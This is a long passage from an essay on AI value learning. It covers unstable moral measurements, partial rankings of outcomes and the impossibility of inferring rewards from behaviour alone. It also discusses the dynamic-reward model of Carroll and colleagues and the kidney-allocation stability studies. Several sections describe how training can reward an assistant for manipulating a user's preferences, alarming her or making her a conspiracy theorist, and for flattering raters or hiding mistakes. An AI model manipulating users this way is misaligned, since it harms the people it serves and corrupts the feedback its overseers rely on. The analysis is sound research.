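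Seasonal changes in moral values can also be mistaken for an AI's influence. A company might survey its users in June, release a new chatbot in July and survey them again in September. If loyalty and authority scores have risen, the company could credit the chatbot with a rise that happens every autumn. It would avoid this mistake by also surveying a comparison group without the new chatbot at the same times. Bazaz and colleagues give a similar warning about research that measures values before and after an intervention.

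For a single user, random measurement error is a bigger problem than the estimated difference between March and June. A six-question loyalty scale with a reliability of 0.7 has a random error of about 0.55 standard deviations, more than twice that difference. Averaging repeated answers reduces this error, but the answers should come from different occasions, because ten answers from a week when the user is anxious could all be off in the same direction.

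Repeated answers can also show whether a shift is noise or a regular response to conditions. Suppose 500 people answer the same loyalty questions every March and June for two years. If the average is the same in both months, and the people whose scores fell between March and June in the first year are no more likely to show a fall in the second, the changes are probably noise. If the average is higher in March both times, something about the season affects people in general. And if the same individuals show the largest falls each year, some people respond more than others, so an AI would have to learn each person's pattern. (A difference between two scores contains the error in both, so a real study might need more people or more sessions.)

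To find out what people are responding to, researchers would have to separate the effect of the season from the effects of anxiety, illness and local events that often change with it. They could record all three at each session, then check whether binding scores still rise in March for people who are well, not anxious and unaffected by recent local events. An experiment could also give randomly chosen participants accurate news about a local outbreak before some sessions and unrelated news before others. If scores rose after the outbreak news and fell back later, the news would be a cause of the shift.

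A cue can affect moral judgement predictably and still be irrelevant to the question being judged. If foul smells reliably made people harsher, a judge would still have no reason to give a longer sentence because the courtroom smelled bad. One way to check whether a cue is relevant is to tell people about its influence and ask them again. The sister might learn that she puts more weight on loyalty after reading about attacks abroad, and decide that the attacks have nothing to do with her brother. The assistant should then discount the answers she gave after reading such news. But someone who puts group loyalty first during a real emergency may stand by that answer once it is over, which would be a short-term version of the conditional values that Dearnaley describes.

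Averaging would be a mistake in that case. Suppose the flood fund's donors give a local family a weight of eight in years when their own region floods and four in dry years, and would defend both figures at any time. An AI that averaged the two would use a weight of six. Because six is above the break-even point of five, the AI would spend everything locally every year, even in dry years, when the donors would want the money to go abroad.

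## Whether stable intuitions would settle what an AI should do

Suppose that asking people on enough occasions revealed a core of moral intuitions that everyone shares and that never changes. An AI would then have a stable, shared target, but that target might still not determine what the AI should do in every case. Everyone could agree that suffering and betrayal are bad, for example, and still have no answer for the sister, who must allow one or the other.

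### Rankings with gaps

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley describes human moral intuitions as an "approximate partial ordering". A partial ordering ranks some pairs of outcomes as better, worse or level, and leaves the other pairs open. Many utility functions (formulas that give every outcome a score) match all the comparisons that people are sure of but rank the remaining pairs differently from one another.

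The nursing home can serve as a small example. Suppose the assistant could bring about any of four outcomes:

- **Transfer:** the brother moves to a day job on lower pay, and somebody else watches the residents at night.
- **Dismissal:** the brother loses his job, and somebody else watches the residents at night.
- **Silence:** the brother keeps his night job and goes on sleeping, but no resident comes to serious harm.
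- **Death:** a resident dies unattended, and the brother loses his job.

Suppose that everyone's intuitions agree on four of the six pairs of outcomes. Transfer is better than dismissal because it protects the residents equally well and harms the brother less, and transfer, dismissal and silence are all better than death. The other two pairs, silence against transfer and silence against dismissal, remain open because both require weighing loyalty against care. Three of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes fit everything that people agree on.

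| Ranking, best first | If the home has a day job for him | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, transfer, dismissal, death | Don't send the message | Don't send the message |
| Transfer, silence, dismissal, death | Send it and ask for a transfer | Don't send the message |
| Transfer, dismissal, silence, death | Send it and ask for a transfer | Send the message |

An assistant could respect every shared intuition and still act in any of these ways.

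Even a complete ranking wouldn't be enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the first ranking is correct, with scores of 10 for silence, 8 for transfer and −990 for death. If not sending the message carries a risk of death, a guaranteed transfer becomes the better choice once that risk exceeds 0.2%. If death scores −90 instead, the ranking stays the same but the threshold rises to 2%.

One response is to stop looking for a single score. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as loyalty, liberty and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, anyone writing a utility function has to invent exchange rates between them or leave some out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise objects that summing up people's values in one utility function assumes they can always be traded off. The usual technical alternative is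 to keep every option that no other option clearly beats, a set called the Pareto frontier. In the example, the frontier is transfer and silence. The assistant can drop the other two options, but it still needs the sister to choose.

Developers may not notice such gaps because of how they collect feedback. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make people pick one of two options, without letting them answer that the two can't be compared. If a hundred people split evenly between transfer and silence, they may think the two are equally good, be unsure which is better, or find them incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that behaviour rarely distinguishes these possibilities.

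It can help to ask the sister whether a slightly higher wage for the day job would decide the matter. It should if she thinks transfer and silence are exactly equal, but if she finds them incomparable, she will probably be as torn as before.

### Planners and rewards

It is hard to fill the gaps by watching what people do, because many sets of wants can explain the same behaviour, even when the person acts perfectly rationally. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have long known this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a worse problem for people who make mistakes.

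They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, scores what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and it contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person does in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the human policy π perfectly, so more observation would teach it nothing. It still can't work out the reward function R, because any reward function is compatible with π if the planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

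Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations do about as well as any explanation can:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants only to behave in exactly this way, and succeeds.
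- The person wants never to behave in this way, and always fails.

No explanation can be much shorter than the program for π, because running the explanation's planner on its reward produces π. Each of the absurd explanations needs only that program and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation probably needs more, since it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, so a critic can reply that the sensible explanation might be the shortest way to generate human behaviour.

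That reply doesn't deal with reversed explanations. Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can be changed so that the person wants the opposite of everything and has a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

The same trick works in physics, where one can always replace a law with a strange equivalent. This causes physicists little trouble because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two physical theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. But an AI has to act as well as predict, and if it acted on the opposite of what someone wants, it would work against that person at every opportunity.

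### A disgusting but harmless act

A teacher reads a story about a man who cooks and eats his dead dog, and she condemns him. Suppose her condemnation in every case equals *h* + 3*d*, where *h* is the harm an act does and *d* is how disgusting it is. An AI can measure the 3 exactly and still be unable to tell whether it is the weight she gives to purity or the size of a mistake she keeps making.

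| Explanation | Her reward function | Her planner | What the AI should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity matters to her | Harm and impurity are both bad | Works well | Respect her verdict |
| A disease response misfired | Only harm is bad | Adds condemnation when something seems infectious | Treat her verdict as an error |

The AI could tell her that the meat was safe. If she still condemns the man, she may care about purity, or she may feel disgust despite knowing the meat is safe, just as people can be afraid on a glass floor that they know will hold. If she stops condemning him, she may never have cared about purity, or she may care about it and now consider the meat pure. Her response therefore wouldn't settle whether purity matters to her.

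People still make such judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. People can't have derived these from observation alone. If people inherit some of these assumptions, an AI could copy how they interpret one another, as well as their evolved intuitions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so culture must supply some of the assumptions.

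Examining the brain might help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. If she were a computer program, one could read the code to see which calculation she made, provided that its labels meant what they seemed to mean, but neurons have no labels. When Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would solve the problem, Armstrong guessed that it would not, unless researchers could also translate the model into beliefs, preferences and biases.

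### Evolution as a theory of error

Dearnaley thinks evolutionary psychology can supply the missing "theory of errors". If disgust evolved to keep people away from infection, and the cooked dog could not infect anyone, then the teacher's verdict looks like an error, and the 3 would be attributed to her planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered a similar idea. Some apparently irrational behaviour may have been a sensible use of limited brainpower in ancestral surroundings, and an AI could use this to infer what kind of planner to expect. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that the idea wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's goals.

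The sister's case shows why this objection matters. Care evolved for one's own children, not for elderly strangers, so a theory that counts every response outside its original function as an error would reject her concern for the residents along with the teacher's disgust. It would also reject parents' love for an adopted child, and hardly anyone would accept these conclusions.

If anything separates the teacher's disgust from the love of an adopted child, it is whether the person endorses the response. Two people could learn the same facts about how disgust evolved. One might decide that the man did nothing wrong, while the other might say that a family dog deserves a burial, wherever that feeling came from. The evolutionary explanation is equally true of both, so it can't determine which of them made an error. An AI can still use it to decide when to ask whether someone endorses a response,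 since a response that doesn't protect against any current danger is worth reconsidering.

Asking people what they endorse brings back part of the original problem, because their answers are also behaviour and may reflect a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. An AI would therefore need an assumption about which answers to trust, perhaps those that people give when they are calm and well informed. That assumption seems reasonable, but it is normative, and evolutionary psychology doesn't provide it.

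### Newer work on inferring values

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely which assumptions make the problem solvable. It studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that may succeed or fail, while an AI sees only the choices. Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that really works 40% of the time will seem to work 40% + (0.5 × 60%), or 70%, of the time. An unbiased user with an option that really works 70% of the time would behave identically if both started with the same beliefs, so the AI could not tell the two users apart however long it watched.

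The AI can do better if it is allowed to intervene and the bias depends on what the user already believes. The surer someone with confirmation bias is that an option works, the more likely they are to overlook a failure. If the AI makes the option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up, while a biased user with a strong enough belief will probably keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a finite number of such failures is enough to tell the two apart, but their guarantee doesn't extend to biases that don't depend on belief. A disgust response that persists whatever the teacher is told looks more like one of those. Few users would welcome an assistant that arranged failures in their lives to see how they reacted.

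Feedback on chatbots has a similar difficulty. The usual method assumes that people choose between two answers according to the difference in value. In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, the log-odds of a choice also depend on how much attention the person pays:

log-odds = default tendency + attention × difference in value

If there is no default tendency, people choose the better answer about 62% of the time whether attention is 1 and the difference is 0.5, or attention is 0.1 and the difference is 5. A near-even split can therefore mean that the difference is small or that it is large but hard to notice, and collecting more choices won't show which it is. Xing also gives an example in which most people pick the better answer in every pair, yet the standard method ranks the best answer below another. Other measurements may help, because in a separate set of visual comparisons,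 people's response times and eye movements contained information that their choices did not.

Inference is harder still when people are learning how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found that an observer can learn to choose well on a learner's behalf by assuming only that the learner's average losses shrink towards zero. But under that assumption, no method is guaranteed to recover how much better one option is than another. With a stronger assumption about how the learner's choices settle down, the observer can recover these differences too. The sister's assistant needs them because it has to compare the strength of her concern for the residents with the strength of her loyalty.

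AI systems can still predict behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the method's success at predicting the paths of vehicles and guiding self-driving cars. It also reports that observers can identify rewards exactly if they already know some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. Like the other assumptions, that knowledge has to come from outside the observed behaviour.

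### Votes for copies and a trillion lives

People sometimes face cases that no earlier decision covers. When southern states began leaving the United States in 1860, the Constitution did not say what a president could do about it, and two presidents extended its text differently. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it, while his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed that power.

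Evolved intuitions have similar gaps, and digital minds would expose them. Suppose a town of 100 people votes 60 to 40 against a casino. One of the 40 then has her mind copied into a computer, and the program makes 30 more copies of itself. If every copy may vote, the casino wins 71 to 60. Dearnaley thinks an uploaded human mind should have moral weight because its motives evolved, but he would make near-identical copies share one unit of weight or make copying expensive. One of his critics similarly proposed giving each distinct AI model one share to divide among its copies.

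If a person were copied, it would seem fair at first for the copies to share one vote, but much less fair after twenty years, when they have different jobs, friends and opinions. In ancestral groups, each body had one mind and one life, so counting bodies, minds or lives always gave the same answer. The intuition that everyone should count equally worked without distinguishing them, so we can't learn which of the three an AI should count now by studying how that intuition evolved.

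Very large populations cause a different difficulty. An AI that maximised total well-being would choose a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each over 10 billion people with a well-being of 80 each, because the totals are 1,000 billion and 800 billion. Many people find this choice appalling, and the philosopher Derek Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. Their reaction may express a value, or it may come from an inability to imagine a trillion lives. The same doubt arose in the teacher's case, but here there is less evidence to resolve it, because nobody has ever had to make such a choice.

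*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what AI agents might do in a changed environment when their past behaviour fits several models of the world. A designer could treat human values in the same way, by working out the range of verdicts that fit what people have judged so far. If the range is wide, the AI should not act as though it had found the answer.

### Ruling out catastrophe

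The three rankings in the nursing-home example place silence differently, but all put death last. An assistant that can't tell which ranking is right can still refuse any plan likely to end in death when a safer one is available. The same reasoning applies to human extinction, which people with very different foundation profiles would reject. Dearnaley's hard constraint on survival therefore doesn't require a complete account of human values.

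*Safe AI and moral AI* offers a reason to start with such constraints. It treats making an AI behave morally and keeping it from unduly endangering people as separate goals, and argues that avoiding large-scale harm should come first when the two conflict. A loose evolved core is much better suited to keeping an AI safe than to making it moral.

The constraint still depends on a normative assumption. An AI that took people to want the opposite of what they seem to want would conclude that they want to go extinct and keep failing. No observation could refute this, so the designer has to rule it out by assumption. But she can state that assumption openly, and people who disagree about loyalty or purity would have no reason to object to it.

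She also has to decide how much risk to allow. A powerful AI that refused every act with any chance of catastrophe could do almost nothing, and doing nothing has its own risks. The partial ordering doesn't set this limit, because knowing that death is the worst outcome doesn't show whether the assistant should tolerate a 0.2% or a 2% risk of it.

In unprecedented cases, people may not agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Deleting a million digital minds would be routine maintenance if they have no moral weight and an atrocity if they do. A reader of Dearnaley's post suggested giving such minds a single right, to have their state stored until society is able to treat them properly. If people later concluded that the minds mattered, they could restart them.

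## What happens to value learning when people's values change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it disobeys the other.

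The problem is harder if the assistant can affect what Alice wants. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then go on eating badly, feel no guilt about it and be truly satisfied with her assistant. Yet when she made her first request, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

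### How training can reward a change in values

Developers usually train a system to get the highest total from a reward function that they treat as constant, but its scores depend on what people want at the time. For example, a video site may reward its recommender for clicks. If one conspiracy video makes a viewer much more likely to click on the next twenty, showing it raises the total just as finding better videos would. The developers then reward the system for changing what she wants, even though they never asked it to.

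Chatbots raise a similar problem because people usually rate an answer after reading it. An answer can get a high rating because it is good, but also because it flatters the rater or hides its mistakes.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation doesn't remove the assumption that values are constant. A personalised assistant still takes its current estimate of the user's preferences as its target. Its recommendations also shape the data it later learns from, and this loop can make users more alike and serve them less well.

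Experiments provide some evidence that platforms change people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a study in which altering what 689,003 Facebook users saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Polarisation is closer to morality than a passing emotion is, but these results don't show whether a feed can change the weight someone gives to loyalty or care.

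### A model in which the reward function moves

Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world and a single reward function scores the results. In a DR-MDP, actions can also change the reward function.

Suppose the sister lets an assistant choose her news on two evenings. Each evening, it can show her either an ordinary bulletin or an alarming one about dangers from outsiders. She is calm at the start.

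| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| sₜ | The state of the outside world at step t | Stays the same |
| θₜ | The person's current reward parameters, meaning everything in her mind that affects how she evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions | Calm or alarmed |
| aₜ | The AI's action | An ordinary or an alarming bulletin |
| T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ given sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) | The probability of each possible next state and next set of parameters | An alarming bulletin leaves her alarmed, and an ordinary one leaves her calm |
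| R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | The score that a person with parameters θ gives to a step | See the next table |

The AI can change the parameters because, under T, their next value θₜ₊₁ depends on the AI's current action aₜ. In the model, any of the sister's possible selves can also score any step, so her calm self can score the news she would watch if she were alarmed.

| Who is judging | Ordinary bulletin | Alarming bulletin |
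|---|---|---|
| The calm sister | 4 | −2 |
| The alarmed sister | 0 | 12 |

An assistant trained on the rating she gives each bulletin at the time gets 4 + 4 = 8 from two ordinary bulletins and −2 + 12 = 10 from two alarming ones. Alarming her lowers the first evening's rating by six points and raises the second's by eight. If asked beforehand, she would have scored the alarming plan at −4.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, so influencing him gives a higher total score only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for models where a person can change from one self to another but not back. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the second self's long-run average score is higher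 than any the first self could reach.

Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable cure. A system that looked only one evening ahead would leave the calm sister calm, but it would choose clickbait every time, because clickbait pays at once and the user loses trust later. (The wish to avoid clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.)

One could defend the alarming plan by saying that the sister gets more out of her news when she is alarmed, if the score of 12 is right. This defense assumes that both selves use the same scale and that their scores can be added. The calm sister could block the plan by lowering her −2 to −20, but the alarmed sister could then raise her 12 to 40. The model has no rule for deciding which of them is exaggerating.

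The designer could treat her frame of mind as part of the state and write one reward function that depends on it, but would still have to decide which version of her scores each step. If each version scores her own evening, alarm again gets the higher total.

### Which self should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose scores the AI should maximise. Three of them give these totals for the sister's two evenings:

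| Bulletins | Each moment's self | Initial self | Final self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary, alarming | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Alarming, ordinary | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Alarming, alarming | 10 | −4 | 24 |

Serving the final self allows the most manipulation. It is reasonable in principle because people often judge a decision better in hindsight, but here the assistant has shaped that later judgment. Once alarmed, the sister approves of both alarming bulletins. Even with only one evening, manipulation would score higher, 12 to 4. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles serving the final self.

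Judging outcomes by the sister's initial self protects her only because she started out calm. If she had been alarmed when the assistant first learned her preferences, it would keep her alarmed, and would alarm her again if she calmed down by herself, since only her first set of scores counts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the assistant every month might not fix it, because while she was alarmed she would ask for more of what kept her that way.

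The initial self can also want changes that would make the person miserable. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The strictest notion requires something close to unanimity. The AI may follow a plan π only if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as the plan of doing nothing:

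EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing), for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total score that the self with parameters θ expects from plan π, and Θ is the set of selves she could become. Among the plans that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues call this ParetoUD.

If doing nothing results in ordinary news, the calm sister vetoes every plan that includes an alarming bulletin. The assistant could still add a weather forecast that both selves liked, but it couldn't take any action they disagreed about. In Bob's case, every action would be vetoed, so the assistant could only do nothing.

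The result also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the sister's television already showed her alarming news every night, her alarmed self would veto any plan to replace it, so the rule would keep her alarmed. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

Other notions run into the same difficulties. An AI could serve the selves a person would have had without it, but then it would not try to make her wiser than she would have become anyway, and it would still push the poet into poetry. It could instead serve her current self at each moment without changing how she develops, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only plan that meets this condition is to do nothing.

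No formula based only on the scores can get every case right. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI fitness trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while tired but is glad of them once energised. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model.

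### Changed answers about kidneys

Unlike the model's designer, who knows each self's scores, developers have only people's answers, and must work out whether a different answer comes from a different self or from a moment's inattention. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, examined how hard this is. They asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and how many violent crimes they had committed.

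Each session contained 60 choices and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six choices appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients sometimes on opposite sides of the screen, so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and the results are for this group. They may be more conscientious than those who dropped out, so answers in the wider population could be less stable.

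Seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient in the easiest repeated choices, but the facts split evenly in the hardest. For example, one patient had waited nine years instead of seven and had committed no crimes, while the other had four children instead of two and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

Response stability is how often a person gave their usual answer, meaning the more frequent one, when a choice was repeated. Someone who saw a pair ten times and picked patient A eight times has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so only about 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten showings, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one. The 20% rate for the least stable choice is therefore more than half the rate expected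 from guessing.

Model stability concerns the rule behind the answers. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to all 60 choices. They then compared how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, stability is 0.7. As with questionnaire scores, measurement error alone would produce some disagreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence of change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Long gaps also necessarily fall between early and later sessions, and people may have been growing tired of the task by the later ones.

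Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median on both measures. When a neural network was trained on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points, but this model was less accurate for every group. Some gap is unavoidable because no method can predict random choices. But for the unstable group, errors also increased with time since training, and the increase was clear for three of the four training sessions. A constant level of noise wouldn't cause that increase, but noise that grew from session to session could.

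### Reflection or fatigue

People who gave stable answers to the repeated choices came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Suppose a participant begins by weighing patients' life expectancy, children, waiting time and drinking, and by the fifth session looks almost only at life expectancy. She may have concluded that drinking shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, or she may be bored and have found a quick way through 60 choices. An AI should follow the new rule in the first case and probably ignore it in the second, but she could give the same 60 answers in both.

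Response times are also inconclusive. Answers were slightly less stable on choices that took people longer, which suggests that some changes came from thinking hard about difficult cases. But among people with unstable answers, those whose models were also unstable answered faster than those whose models were stable, which looks more like carelessness.

Existing methods assume either that preferences have changed, and so give recent choices more weight, or that unusual choices are mistakes. Suppose a participant is asked ten times which of two patients should get a kidney, and picks patient A the first six times and B the last four. A method that treats the minority answer as noise gives the kidney to A. If each answer instead counts for 80% as much as the one after it, B wins with a weighted total of 2.95 to A's 1.51. A developer can't justify either method without knowing why the participant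 switched.

A third possibility is that her values haven't changed and she is compromising for now. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes an employee who values honesty but whose manager tells her to withhold some information from a client until negotiations are over. An assistant that gave the most weight to her latest choices could conclude that she no longer cares about honesty. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI should reason about values over long periods, because people tend to return to their values over time.

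Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough and that developers should also ask for people's reasons. To do this, they could show the participant her old and new rules, with a pair of patients for which the rules give different answers. If she says that drinking shouldn't count, the change looks like the result of reflection, though people can also invent reasons afterwards. Developers could also test for fatigue by giving randomly chosen participants ten choices per session instead of 60. If those participants kept considering all the facts while the others simplified, fatigue would be the better explanation.

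### Ways of tracking values

Recent proposals try to track changes in values instead of assuming that values stay fixed. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two from 2024. The first, ProgressGym, treats alignment as moral progress and uses historical moral data to guide later decisions. The second, by Klassen and colleagues, evaluates how well an AI satisfies the people it affects over a whole course of events instead of one output at a time. For example, if two sisters share the care of a parent, an unequal split one week could be fair if the work evens out over the year.

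Kanwal and Tran offer a more detailed scheme, which they call constructive alignment. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values, which are the most persistent. They think AI will inevitably influence people's preferences, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They also object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always passes its test.

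In their model, as in the dynamic-reward model, preferences are part of what changes over time. They separate the person's beliefs from her preferences, and the AI's choice of action from the way designers let it present information. The AI then tries to improve her well-being within five limits, which apply to the sister's news roughly as follows:

- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't set her wish for exciting news against her longer-term commitments.
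- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should approve of how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some comparison policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

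Reflective endorsement alone would not protect her, because it relies on her preferences at the end, and the alarmed sister approves of having been alarmed. Epistemic integrity would rule out invented or exaggerated threats, but an assistant could also alarm her with a selection of true stories. If these left her with no false beliefs about how common such events are, only bounded influence would rule out using them.

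That limit needs a comparison policy and a maximum amount of change, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They also admit that a comparison with no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. A rule that stops an AI from making the sister alarmed could equally stop it from helping her recover from years of alarming television. (Deciding which changes count as improvements requires a further standard.)

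### The evolved core as an anchor

One of Carroll and colleagues' eight notions, privileged reward, allows for such a standard. The designer picks one set of parameters, θ*, and the AI judges everything by it, whatever the person currently wants. They list coherent extrapolated volition as an example. They see nothing wrong with this notion if the designer chooses θ* well, but their model doesn't include a way to choose it.

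An evolved core that hardly changes would have one clear advantage in that role over some of the other notions, under which an AI can raise its score by changing the person who does the scoring. A news feed might alarm the sister in an evening, but it can't change her genes, so alarming her would not raise the score of alarming bulletins under an inherited standard.

The AI could still change the sister to satisfy the standard, as it would change the reluctant poet. If the core gave great weight to protecting family, an assistant might score well by making her so anxious about her brother that she checked on him every night.

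A bigger problem is that the core may not favour either self. If people inherit the threat-sensitive switch that Buchanan and Powell propose, the sister follows the same inherited rule whether she is calm or alarmed. A designer could say that the rule ought to respond to real dangers, so her alarm is a distortion if she lives in a safe town. That would give the designer a principled reason to reject exaggerated news, but the reason depends on a claim about which signals ought to count.

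Kanwal and Tran's persistent layer of values isn't necessarily the evolved core either. Parents and institutions could keep a value stable by teaching it to each generation, and Tzeng and Dignum state that values are not innate. Persistence is also weak evidence that a value should guide an AI. Bob might remain a conspiracy theorist for life, but that would not show that the AI was right to make him one.

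The core could be more useful as a limit on the selves a person might become. Under the unanimity rule, every self in Θ has a veto, however unlikely that self is. Suppose the assistant offers to test the sister's smoke alarm. Her calm and alarmed selves both want this, so the rule allows it. But if some long series of messages could turn her into someone who wanted the house to burn down, that self could veto the test. So the rule would allow an AI to do less if it could change people more completely.

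If inherited concerns can't be trained out of people, an AI couldn't produce selves like that, and the rule permits whatever all the remaining selves want. For this, the core would only have to keep certain concerns, such as avoiding death and relieving nearby suffering, in every self that an AI could produce; it wouldn't have to rank the two bulletins. It is an open question whether any concern is that resistant. Experiments on people's ordinary learning would not fully answer it, because a capable AI might find ways of changing people's concerns that no parent, school or government has tried.

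## Using moral foundations as coordinates for many value targets

People could inherit the same moral concerns and still disagree about what to do, because they give those concerns different weights. Advocates of pluralistic alignment accept this disagreement and don't look for a single target. On their view, the moral foundations could serve as coordinates. An AI would find out how much weight a person or community gives each foundation, then advise or act based on those weights.

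Moral foundation scores can serve as coordinates for value targets only if a given score means the same thing for everyone who gets it. The scores also have to predict how people choose when foundations conflict, and developers have to be able to make a model act on them.

### A memorial hall on a freezing night

Suppose a town's war memorial is a heated hall, and an AI controls its doors. On a freezing night, several people with nowhere to sleep ask to come in. The AI can open the hall, or keep it locked and direct them to a shelter five miles away.

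The designers rate how well each action serves each foundation. Opening the hall gets 3 for care, because somebody could freeze on the walk, and 1 for equality, because people without homes would get the use of a public building. Locking it gets 1 for each of the other four foundations. It respects the volunteers who paid for the hall (proportionality), the town's dead (loyalty), the by-law that closes the hall at dusk (authority) and a place that many residents hold sacred (purity). The AI multiplies these ratings by people's MFQ-2 scores and adds up the results:

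score(open) = 3 × care + equality

score(lock) = proportionality + loyalty + authority + purity

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "commensurating function" for a formula that combines several objectives into one number. The table shows such a function applied to the American averages from Zakharin and Bates and to two invented neighbourhoods.

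| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Open | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American average | 4.05 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 2.81 | 3.01 | 2.26 | **15.03** | 11.71 |
| Hilltop | 3.70 | 2.20 | 3.90 | 3.70 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 13.30 | **14.80** |
| Harbour | 4.40 | 3.56 | 3.36 | 1.92 | 2.02 | 1.32 | **16.76** | 8.62 |

Hilltop's profile favours locking the hall and Harbour's favours opening it. If each neighbourhood has half of the town's residents, the town's average profile is exactly the American one. That average favours opening by a comfortable margin, so an AI that used it would open the hall with no sign that half the town disagreed. Even if Hilltop had 80% of the residents, the average would still narrowly favour opening, because Harbour's margin is more than five times as large as Hilltop's.

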